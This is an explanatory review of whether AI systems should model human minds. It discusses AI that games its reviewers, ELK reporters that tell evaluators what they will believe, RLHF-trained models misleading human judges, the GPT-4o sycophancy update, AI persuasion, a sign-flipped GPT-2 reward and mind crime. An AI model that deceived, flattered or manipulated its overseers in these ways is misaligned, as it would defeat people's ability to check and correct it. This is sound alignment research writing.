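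Scientist AI still relies on a model of people, because an honest Predictor has to model how they plan and deceive. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio compared it to a psychologist. He also said that a system guarding another AI must be at least as smart as that AI, so a Predictor guarding a superintelligence would need a superhuman understanding of people. Scientist AI is consistent with step 3 of the five-step argument, that the system must represent human cognition, but is an objection to step 4, that this makes the system harder to make safe. The design also depends on human values, because somebody must decide which harms the code should check for.

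### Limiting side effects

Designers could penalise a system for changing things instead of listing everything it should protect. In a simple version, each plan gets the score R − λD, where R measures how well the plan does the task, D measures how much the resulting world differs from the one where the system did nothing, and λ sets the weight of that difference. A system asked to build a power plant won't build one at all if λ is very high, and might boil the river if λ is very low.

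The hard part is defining D. If it measures how much matter the system moves, digging the foundations counts as worse than leaking an odourless poison. If it measures how much people would mind, it needs a human model. People can only care about things they can in some way notice or think about, so a middle option might be to tell the system to leave all such things roughly as they are, without saying which ones matter. One objection is that people judge food, music and faces with parts of the brain they don't understand, so it is hard to say in advance what they would notice.

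The penalty also discourages good side effects. If the system happens to cure a disease in the town while building the plant, every survivor makes the world differ more from what it would have been. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that limits on side effects make most sense for agents that act directly in the real world, which are likely to need human models anyway. The method seems best for small jobs where the system should do one thing and leave everything else alone.

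### Widening people's options

An assistant could also help people without knowing what they want, by giving them more control over what happens. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) measures this control by the mutual information between a person's action and the future, which is how much knowing the action helps an observer predict what happens later. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to choose cake or fruit. If the kitchen contains both, her choice settles what she eats, and the mutual information is one bit. If she will get cake whatever she chooses, it is zero. The assistant tries to maximise the sum of the mutual information over time, giving less weight to later moments.

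The paper proves that this sum sets a minimum for people's average reward under certain assumptions, including that people can eventually reach every state from any other. The average is over a very wide range of possible wishes, all equally likely, so the result guarantees nothing to a person who wants one particular thing.

Myers and colleagues tested the assistant in two simple games, neither of which involved real people. In the first, it moved blocks out of the way of a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal. An older method of the same kind did equally well with two blocks, but with more blocks it did worse than an assistant that moved at random, and the new method did much better. In the second game, Overcooked, the assistant helped a program that imitated human players to prepare meals in three different kitchens. It scored about 72, 8 and 91, compared with 60, 6 and 39 for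 an assistant that tried to infer the player's reward, and 59, 6 and 69 for one that moved at random. Trying to infer the reward was therefore no better than moving at random in the first two kitchens, and much worse in the third. The comparison shows that the new method works in these games, but not that it beats a competent attempt to find out what someone wants.

The method also measures control by what people actually do. If Ruth always eats cake, her choice carries no information, and the assistant gains nothing by keeping fruit in the house. If she asks it to lock the cake away, obeying could lower its score, because she would then have only fruit. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. This limits where they can go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to prevent them from having the child.

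They describe their method as needing no model of the human. It doesn't need a reward function or a theory of how people choose, but it learns to predict where a person's actions will lead, given how that person behaves. This counts as a behavioural model under the broad definition of a human model. Later versions also contain one. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), an assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the important decisions to the programmer, so it relies on a language model's estimate of what the programmer would write next. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the idea to whole populations, so that the AI tries to share power fairly. The AI doesn't try to find out people's actual goals, but it assumes a model of how people would behave if they had various goals.

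| Design | How it works | Information about people that remains | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-only system | Learns from simulations and mathematics | Clues in the tasks people set | Components, theorems, materials |
| Corrigible or instruction-following system | Does what its operators mean and lets them stop it | What the operators mean and believe | Anything the operators want, good or bad |
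| Formally verified system | Runs only after a proof that it meets a specification | Whatever the specification mentions | Narrow jobs in well-understood settings |
| Scientist AI | Estimates probabilities without pursuing goals | A detailed model of how people think, plan and deceive | Research, and checking other systems |
| Limits on side effects | Loses points for changing the world | Whatever decides which changes count | Small jobs that should leave everything else alone |
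| Widening options | Increases people's control over the future | How people behave and where their actions lead | Everyday help when goals are unclear |

### What could ants ask of people?

Most of these designs rely on people to say what they want, or at least to understand what a system offers them. That might not be enough if the system understood far more than they did. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and that the humans record the results in a series of memoirs.

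In the first memoir, the humans do the tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges for the colony and spearing anteaters. When a disease breaks out, they don't know how to treat it, because no ant ever asked them to study medicine. In the second, the humans are free to pursue the satisfaction of killing anteaters however they like, so they set up enormous anteater farms and release the animals beside the colony to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

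Stricter rules prevent the farms, but many colonies still die under each of them. If humans may study anything but may act only as before, they identify a deadly fungus and go on building bridges. If they may only give information, an arrangement Conitzer compares to Scientist AI, they can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infection to them. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, they lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal drug.

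The last two memoirs allow the humans to do much more. In one, they may do anything that leaves the anthill and the ants' surroundings unchanged, and they fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting the ants on Earth. In the other, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides to send some ants into space at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is a right answer, since ants that understood physics would no longer be much like ants. The council might end up doing whatever humans think is good for ants.

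A superintelligence that obeys people still needs a model of them. Suppose humans had to obey ants. If the humans did only what ants can understand, they would need to know little about ants' wishes, but they couldn't use most of their own knowledge. To use it, they would have to extrapolate what the ants would want, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, and this would require a very detailed model of ants.

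Conitzer discusses several ways the comparison could fail. A superintelligence might be only somewhat cleverer than people, who could then follow its reasoning with a lot of effort and help. He thinks human intelligence is unlikely to be close to the limit already, given how recently humans evolved. He is more open to the idea that people can keep learning, through language and culture, until nothing important is beyond them, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it. Researchers may also be worried about more modest systems, which surpass people in speed or engineering but not in everything, and instructions might work much better for those.

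People also have an advantage over the ants, because they know that they might not understand what is going on. They could tell a superintelligence to do nothing that it can't explain to them. Conitzer accepts that some people might settle for such limits, as long as they admit what they are giving up. A town could easily do without a power plant that nobody understands, but refusing a cure for a plague on the same grounds would be much harder.

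## Is a system that models its judges harder to check?

Even if nobody fully understands an AI system, experts could still review its design, as engineers might review the plans for a power plant. Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument against using human models is that doing so makes this kind of review less reliable.

### Reviewing a transit system

*Thoughts on Human Models* describes a hypothetical case in which an advanced AI is used to design the mass transit system for a new city. Its engineers aren't certain it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data about an imaginary city, then on data about some much stranger ones. Each time it produces a sensible-looking design, with measurements and arguments to support it. The engineers then have to decide whether to trust the AI with the real city.

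Kumar and Garrabrant think the difficulty of checking a system should depend partly on whether it models people. If a system knows a lot about trains and nothing about people, a train design that looks good probably does so because it is good. If the system also knows what reviewers look for, it may have tailored the design to them instead.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 per cent of the system's designs are good, and that reviewers pass 90 per cent of the good designs and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, 90 good ones and 90 bad ones pass, so half of the designs that pass are good. If modelling the reviewers lets the system raise the pass rate for bad designs to 60 per cent, 540 bad designs pass along with the same 90 good ones, and only about 14 per cent of the designs that pass are good.

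In general, passing the review multiplies the odds that a design is good by

P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad).

This ratio is 9 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. If it fell to 1, the engineers would learn nothing from the review, however carefully they did it.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to teaching to the test. An exam fairly measures what students know if they have studied the subject, but if they have studied only past papers, it measures how well they pass exams, and very high marks become increasingly weak evidence that they know the subject.

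Leaving out the human model does not completely solve the problem, because engineers who reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again are also selecting for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure from a system that models its reviewers. Engineers might go through a dozen versions, whereas such a system could test a million designs on its model before showing one to anybody.

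Kumar and Garrabrant extend the argument to everything else overseers would want to catch, such as a system breaking into secure computers or hiding what it is doing. A good psychological model makes all of this easier because it predicts which mistakes the overseers will make. The two also think that only a small design change separates a system that models people accurately from one that manipulates them. If a system can predict how any argument will affect a reviewer, it can search for the argument with the effect it wants, though it would also need a reason to search.

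### The guarded diamond

The engineers could also ask the system whether its design has a hidden fault. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines whether they could trust the answer.

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then carries out a sequence whose predicted footage people would approve of. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anybody to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. The footage would look perfect. But the predictor could hardly have predicted it without working out that the camera would be filming a photograph, so the information people need is somewhere inside the system.

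To extract this information, designers train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator converts the predictor's calculations into human terms and reports what they imply. A human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. When the thief leaves the photograph, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

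If the people supplying the training answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better, because it predicts the mistakes too. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on an arms race in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

A few months earlier, in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano had considered a remedy close to Kumar and Garrabrant's. If the system knew nothing about people, it would have no human model to reuse, and honest answers might be the easiest thing for it to learn. He saw two ways this could fail. The world is full of things people have made, which reveal how people think, and even without them, the system might be able to infer how people see the world from the training answers. He was also uneasy about relying for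 safety on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated machine. He preferred methods that would work even if the system understood people well, and said he might return to hiding information if everything else failed.

Early the next year, Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes totalling $274,000. Some entrants suggested detecting a human simulator by its inner workings. A simulator has to reason much as a person does, so designers could check whether its workings help another program predict human behaviour, and penalise it if they do. The Center replied that training might instead produce a scrambled human simulator, which gives the same answers but has workings that nobody can adapt to another purpose. If simulating a person is much easier than translating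 honestly, even the scrambled simulator might be easier to learn than an honest translator.

A proposal could win a prize if it withstood the objections already listed, and the organisers then described further cases in which the winning proposals might fail. They wanted a method with no conceivable counterexample, a much higher standard than engineers usually apply. A method that fails in some imaginable case might still work in practice.

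### Can feedback guarantee an honest answer?

The problem was still open in June 2026, when Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalised it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it reports what the system considers most probable, and truthful if it is correct. They prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information. Rewarding correct answers might therefore seem like a way for designers to produce honesty.

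Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system trained on a human engineer's labels to report whether computer programs contain errors. Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 programs and wrongly approves 20 of them, always because she forgets about leap years. A system that reports the truth matches 980 of her labels, while one that predicts her opinion can match all 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern the system can learn, then every system that performs optimally on the training objective in all circumstances simulates the evaluator instead of being honest.

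Correcting the 20 labels is not enough, because both systems would then score 1,000 and would differ only on later programs with errors too subtle for the engineer to find. The second theorem covers this case. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favor any of the systems that perform equally well, training may produce the simulator.

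The word "may" makes this result much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Like the theorems of Cross and colleagues about catastrophic functions, it can't be used to calculate how often training would go wrong. It also doesn't cover methods that favour honest systems based on something other than their answers, such as their internal workings. The Alignment Research Center used scrambled simulators to challenge those methods, but these were imagined cases rather than a proof.

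The theorems make the problem too easy in one respect, because they assume that the system and the engineer describe the world with the same concepts. A superintelligence might describe a vault using concepts that match no human ones. Friedl and colleagues add that their results apply equally to systems without goals, such as Bengio's Scientist AI. Removing a system's goals therefore does not remove the ambiguity, at least when the system is trained on people's judgements.

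### Training on approval

Companies already train language models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the model then learns to give answers that this program scores highly. The second program is a model of the raters' approval.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing. One small language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly. To train the programming model, the researchers replaced human ratings with a reward for passing the two simplest tests, because their evaluators also relied on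 simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The reading model learned to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

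These results now look doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs for one experiment, reran it, and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but the figures in the table aren't a reliable basis for estimating how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

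A commercial product provides better evidence that approval can mislead the people checking a model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

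OpenAI's GPT‑4o update had passed its reviews. Automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and within days the problem was plain. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. A fault that people could recognise only after ten years would have been much harder to catch this way.

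Training on human ratings can produce flattery systematically, not just through one bad update. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in people's ratings carries over into the reward and then into the model's behaviour. The model doesn't need to understand the person it is flattering for this to happen, because "agree with the user" is a very simple rule.

### Out-arguing the experts

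A reviewer who feels safe from flattery might still be persuaded by an argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people to compare AI with skilled human persuaders. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, first released the study in June 2026. In most of the conversations, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again.

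The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This did not significantly improve their results.

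The AI also raised more money. After talking to a professional fundraiser or to Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21.

Most of the advantage seems to have come from volume, not from insight into the listener. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

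Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a system may need to persuade a reviewer only on the day of the decision. However, the participants were members of the public in conversations lasting about 14 minutes, while engineers reviewing a transit system could take months and look everything up. They could also limit how much the system may write, as the experiment did.

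### What ignorance would cost

Withholding knowledge of human psychology from these systems might have prevented very little of this. A program can learn to pass two simple tests, agree with everybody or produce 37 claims without knowing much about people. The evidence supports Kumar and Garrabrant's fear that review will fail, but it points to training on approval and the volume of output as causes at least as much as to models of humans.

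Keeping a system ignorant of people also limits how they can check it, because judging its reasoning teaches it about them, as Shah conceded to Garrabrant. The transit engineers would have to give up most of this oversight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that inspecting the reasoning would cut the pass rate for bad designs from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The share of passing designs that are good would then rise from 50 per cent to 83 per cent. The inspection would still be worthwhile if what the system learned from it raised the pass rate for bad designs back to 5 or 6 per cent, but not if it raised the rate to 60 per cent.

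An ignorant system may also do harm without intending to deceive, because of the gaps in specifications that Kumar and Garrabrant point out. A transit system designed without any knowledge of passengers might give them ninety seconds to change trains, which is too short for an old man with a stick. The reviewers might miss this too, and the system couldn't warn them. If ignorance reduced the share of good designs from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, a design that passed the original review would be good about 16 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 14 per cent for the system that had learned to please its reviewers.

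### When a good assistant hides things

Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that a system that wants what its users want will sometimes withhold information from them. They study assistance games in which the person and the assistant may each see only part of the world. An assistant interferes with observation if it gives the person less information than an otherwise equivalent action would have given.

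A well-aligned assistant often has good reason to be open with the person it helps. In one example, the assistant tries to install some software and can choose whether to record the result. The installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a record, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she should not run it and get 0. With a record, she runs it only when the installation worked and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore records its own failures, whereas a system trained on approval might have a reason to hide them.

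Emmons and colleagues find three situations in which the incentive is reversed. In the first, the assistant knows something it can't communicate. For example, a person is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant can see which ones will work on her computer, so it removes the ones that won't. A grocery program would do the same if it hid grapefruit from Martin because it couldn't tell him about his drug. Someone who knew about this policy would learn more from the shortened list than from the full one.

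In the second case, the assistant tries to learn what the person prefers by making two similar computers look like different types and seeing which one she picks. It then uses this to choose for her later. This is much closer to a trick, even though she benefits.

The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings for a program is better, by either 1 unit or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact difference, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, leaving an expected difference of 4. If the person choosing is noisily rational with β = 1, she picks the better setting with probability e^d/(1 + e^d), where d is the difference she expects. With the summary, she chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time and gets about 3.93 units on average. With the manual, she chooses correctly 73 per cent of the time when the difference is small and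 almost always when it is large, and gets about 3.86 on average. A perfectly aligned assistant would therefore withhold the manual. This counts as interference by the definition, although most people would call it good editing.

An auditor who catches a system hiding something therefore can't conclude that it is misaligned, but can't just take its word that it was being helpful either, because a misaligned system could give the same explanation. Letting the person and the assistant talk freely would help. Emmons and colleagues prove that when they can, at least one of the best ways for them to work together has the assistant hiding nothing and the person taking what she sees at face value. That proof assumes the person chooses perfectly. For people who don't, an auditor could allow summaries as long as the full manual is available on request.

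## Could a model of human minds make the worst outcomes worse?

If a faulty system gets past its reviewers, the damage it does may depend on how much it knows about people. A system that knew only physics could still kill everybody, for instance by using up the oxygen. But Kumar and Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that the very worst outcomes depend on information about human beings. For example, a system would have to know what torments people in order to keep them alive and torment them.

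### A flipped sign

Suppose one grocery program scores Martin's deliveries by how little they cost, and another scores them by how good they are for his health, with a large penalty for grapefruit. A programmer accidentally reverses the sign of both scores. The first program now raises costs by driving the van all over the county, while the second sends Martin as much grapefruit as it can.

Something similar happened at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how they trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful style. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, with people picking the best of four continuations. GPT-2 learned to write continuations y of a passage x that scored highly on

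R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)).

r is the score for predicted approval, π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives to the continuation, and ρ(y|x) is the probability the original model gave to it. The second term penalises drifting away from ordinary language, and β sets its weight.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the penalty kept working. The model was therefore maximising −r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)), which meant writing fluent English that people would rate badly. The instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write only that, even when the passage it was given was innocent. The researchers were asleep, so they found out only when training had finished.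 They suggest that the people rating the text should have had a way to stop the training, like the cord that stops a Toyota production line.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that a sign error reversed the model's reward and produced "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The incident shows that such an error can get past competent engineers, and that a model of what people approve of is also a guide to what they can't stand. But the output was maximally bad only by the standard of the rating instructions, and sexually explicit stories are far from the worst thing people can imagine. GPT-2 also couldn't stop anyone from switching it off. A system that learned under a reversed reward from the start would probably misbehave while it was still weak, so its designers would have time to notice. The incident is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the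 reward were reversed in a system that was already very capable.

A message that is nearly right can do more harm than nonsense. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering gives the example of a fake security warning that hackers sent to the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. An aide asked a colleague whether it was real, and the colleague replied that it was "a legitimate email". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". His reply helped the hackers get into the account, which gibberish would not have done.

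The essay calls this sort of failure a near miss, which can also happen without a flipped sign. An AI told to fill the universe with happy creatures might have a slightly wrong idea of happiness and create minds with severe depression. The essay also gives a rough calculation of the risk from sign errors. Suppose the future would normally contain a millionth of the suffering possible. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, while a sign error would produce all the suffering possible, so the teaching would do more harm than good if the chance of a sign error were above one in a million. The essay describes this calculation as simplistic and notes that near misses may not be worse overall than systems that ignore human values, because an AI built to make paperclips might simulate people in agony if the results were useful to it.

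*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* argues in its 2017 version that such risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. The probability is speculative and hard to check, but if the risks are that severe, even unlikely errors are worth preventing.

### Keeping the worst out of reach

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposes that designers keep early systems well away from any design that could produce a fate worse than death. If V is a complete statement of what people value, a system that maximises V differs from one that maximises −V by only a minus sign.

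He first considers a decoy. Designers could add a term W to the system's goal that makes the worst possible event somebody writing a certain meaningless string on paper. If the sign flipped, the system would cover the universe with paper bearing that string, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. But a clever system would notice that the only reason anyone had to write the string was that its own goal mentioned it, so it would remove W from its successor's goal. The designers could instead choose a harmless event that would happen occasionally anyway, but they would have to give it a small enough weight that the system didn't spend all its effort preventing it.

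Yudkowsky prefers to leave V out of early systems. Such a system would avoid making changes its operators had not approved. If it learned from examples, people would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing this goal might well kill everybody, but the goal would not distinguish torture from other bad outcomes.

He accepts that any system powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it, much as a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34. Engineers can only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. Fates worse than death are a much smaller set of outcomes, so he thinks designers can keep a system far away from them.

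The proposal has become harder to implement since 2017, because a system trained on human writing learns a great deal about torture whether its designers want it to or not. Keeping that knowledge out of the goal still helps, since a flipped sign reverses what a system pursues but not what it knows. However, if every available plan were bad, the shared label would prevent the system from telling its operators which was the least bad, and they would have to work it out themselves.

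### Threats

Kumar and Garrabrant warn that if a system accurately encodes human values and acts on them, anyone who could gain by manipulating it has a reason to threaten those values. A system that cares about people might give in to such threats, just as parents who love their children pay ransoms. Yudkowsky adds that the most effective threat is to bring about the outcome the system ranks lowest, so extortion could make the worst outcomes more likely.

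Suppose a rival threatens to harm people unless the system gives in. The rival would gain 10 units if the system gave in, and would spend 1 unit carrying out the threat if it refused. Making the threat is worthwhile if the chance of the system giving in is more than 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If the system were known to always refuse, the rival would have no reason to threaten it. Its designers would have to be very sure that the rival believed it would refuse, because people would suffer if the threat failed and the rival carried it out.

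A detailed model of human minds adds little to the danger that a rival will coerce the system by threatening to hurt people. The rival has to know what would hurt people, but the system only has to care whether they are hurt, and a crude description such as "people hate being tortured" would be enough. A system that understood people perfectly but cared only about paperclips would ignore the threat. Designers can't protect people just by building an obedient system with no values of its own, because the rival could threaten its operators' families.

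### Models that might be people

Bostrom coined the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of morally relevant beings that exist inside a computation. He argues that a very detailed simulation of a human mind might be conscious. An AI trying to understand human psychology might create a vast number of these simulations, experiment on them, and delete them when it had learned enough. This could happen inside a perfectly obedient system without anyone outside noticing. Nathan Rourke's 2025 book *Mind Crime*, discussed by Ethics Unwrapped, uses the term more widely for the abuse and suffering of digital minds.

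Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* explains how an AI could do this just by trying to make accurate predictions. Astronomers once predicted the planets' positions using arrangements of circles that looked nothing like the solar system. Their predictions improved greatly when they calculated, moment by moment, how a simplified set of planets would move. Likewise, the best way to predict what a person will do may be to simulate a simplified version of that person. If the model correctly predicts that the person will claim to have experiences, it may do so for much the same reasons that the person makes the claim.

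An AI would also consider many possible models. Arbital's *Mindcrime* imagines an AI that runs thousands or millions of hypotheses about an unhappy man, then discards those that don't fit the evidence. If the hypotheses are people, some of them suffer, and the AI kills each one it stops running. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked why it would be cruel to delete a model painlessly if it would never otherwise have existed. Another asked in reply whether your parents should have the right to kill you painlessly.

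Yudkowsky wants a test, which he calls a nonperson predicate, that can show that a computation is not a person. The test must return 1 for every person and may return 0 or 1 for anything else, so a 0 guarantees that a model is not a person, while a 1 means only that it might be. Designers could use several such tests, and a 0 from any of them would be enough to clear a model. The AI would not run a model that got only 1s, although a commenter suggested that it could still reason about the model abstractly.

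A test that always returns 1 is safe but useless. The hard part is finding one that returns 0 for models good enough to predict people, and Yudkowsky admits he doesn't have one. Butnaru, commenting on the idea, points out that running the test on a model must not itself involve mind crime. When a reader asked why the AI couldn't solve the problem for its designers, Yudkowsky replied that it would first have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious.

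Bostrom's argument and Yudkowsky's test both depend on the right computation being enough for consciousness, whatever machine runs it. The philosopher John Searle rejected this, pointing out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anybody wet. On his view, a program could reproduce everything Martin says about his fear without anything being afraid. Defenders of the assumption reply that a simulated calculation still gives a real answer, and that minds may be more like calculations than like rain. Nobody has settled this, but even someone who sees only a 1 per cent chance that such models are conscious might hesitate to run a trillion of them.

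A test for consciousness might also be the wrong test. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI that felt nothing could still be a person. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's idea that, for the purposes of political justice, a person is anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and they argue that neither requires the ability to feel. If they are right, Searle's objection doesn't rule out mind crime, and even proof that a model feels nothing would not mean that designers may do what they like with it.

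Of the four grades of human model, emulations are the most obvious candidates for mind crime. A table of Martin's past orders or a formula for his star ratings could not plausibly be a victim. Cognitive models are harder to judge, because one that calculates from moment to moment how Martin's fear of hospitals affects his other thoughts is getting close to an emulation. Yudkowsky doubts that leaving some parts of a model abstract would guarantee that it was unconscious, because those parts still interact with the rest. Designers also can't rule out mind crime by training a system only to predict behaviour, because the system might do so with a detailed cognitive model inside it.

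### Agents that nobody asked for

People pursue goals, so a system that predicts them has to predict goal-directed reasoning. Kumar and Garrabrant note that this prediction can become a search through possible mechanisms, some of which are themselves goal-directed reasoners. The search might then produce a part of the system with its own goals. They think modelling humans makes this more likely, but only slightly.

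Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Taking control and letting everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and an advanced system should imitate humans well.

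Most of the arguments Cohen and Hutter try to rebut involve a goal-directed part that takes over the imitator. For example, a part that decides what the system should think about might seize the world's resources to make accurate predictions. They reply that this part has only ever affected the calculation it belongs to, so it has no reason to adopt a more complicated theory in which its choices affect the outside world. Another argument is that anything able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which will plan to take over. They answer that a plan has no effect until something carries it out. If the system works out which emails someone would send to order computers, no computers arrive until something sends the emails.

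A part of the system might also imitate people well during training so that it could pursue its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter point out that the only useful thing it would do during training is approve the work of whatever part does the imitating, which takes no ability. They expect training to replace it with something more useful, but admit that this depends on how engineers build the system.

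On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter, Matthew, agreed with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion but not their reasoning. He objected that people have never controlled all of humanity because they couldn't, which is no evidence of what they would do if they could. He thought imitators were probably safe because they wouldn't be very powerful. Another reader replied that somebody with $10 million has little reason to take risks for $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would share this lack of ambition. Matthew said he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take the $10 trillion without other people's consent, given the chance.

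Matthew's objection is stronger against the claim about control than against the claim about extinction. Plenty of people might like to rule the world, but hardly any of them would want humanity to die out. Even "very few" could be too many, though, if many imitators got the chance to accept extinction. If each of a thousand imitators independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting it, the probability that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent.

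A faithful imitation of a person isn't a superintelligence either. Designers could run it much faster or make millions of copies, but no human has ever had those advantages, so it would have no human behaviour to imitate in those conditions. Cohen and Hutter also exclude agents trained to plan over the long term as competently as possible, which they think could well cause extinction. Their argument therefore gives little reassurance about a system that learns from human writing and is then trained extensively to achieve difficult goals.

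### Knowledge of values or copies of minds?

Sign errors and threats require very little knowledge of how minds work. OpenAI's bug required only a model of approval, and a rival can extort a system that has only a short list of things people hate. Both dangers come from putting human values into a system's goal. Mind crime depends on how closely a model resembles a mind, and could happen in a system whose goal doesn't include human values. Unexpected agents can arise without emulation, but the risk probably grows with how much human reasoning a system has to reproduce.

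Removing one pair of dangers can therefore leave the other in place. Bengio's Scientist AI has no goals for a rival to threaten, although a sign error in the code that checks its predictions could release exactly the dangerous ones. But it needs a detailed model of how people think, so mind crime and unexpected agents remain possible. A system working from a hand-written list of values would largely avoid those two dangers but would still be open to sign errors and threats. Coherent extrapolated volition faces all four, because it makes human values the system's goal and needs a detailed model of human minds to find out what those values are.

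## Do impossibility proofs rule out safe alignment?

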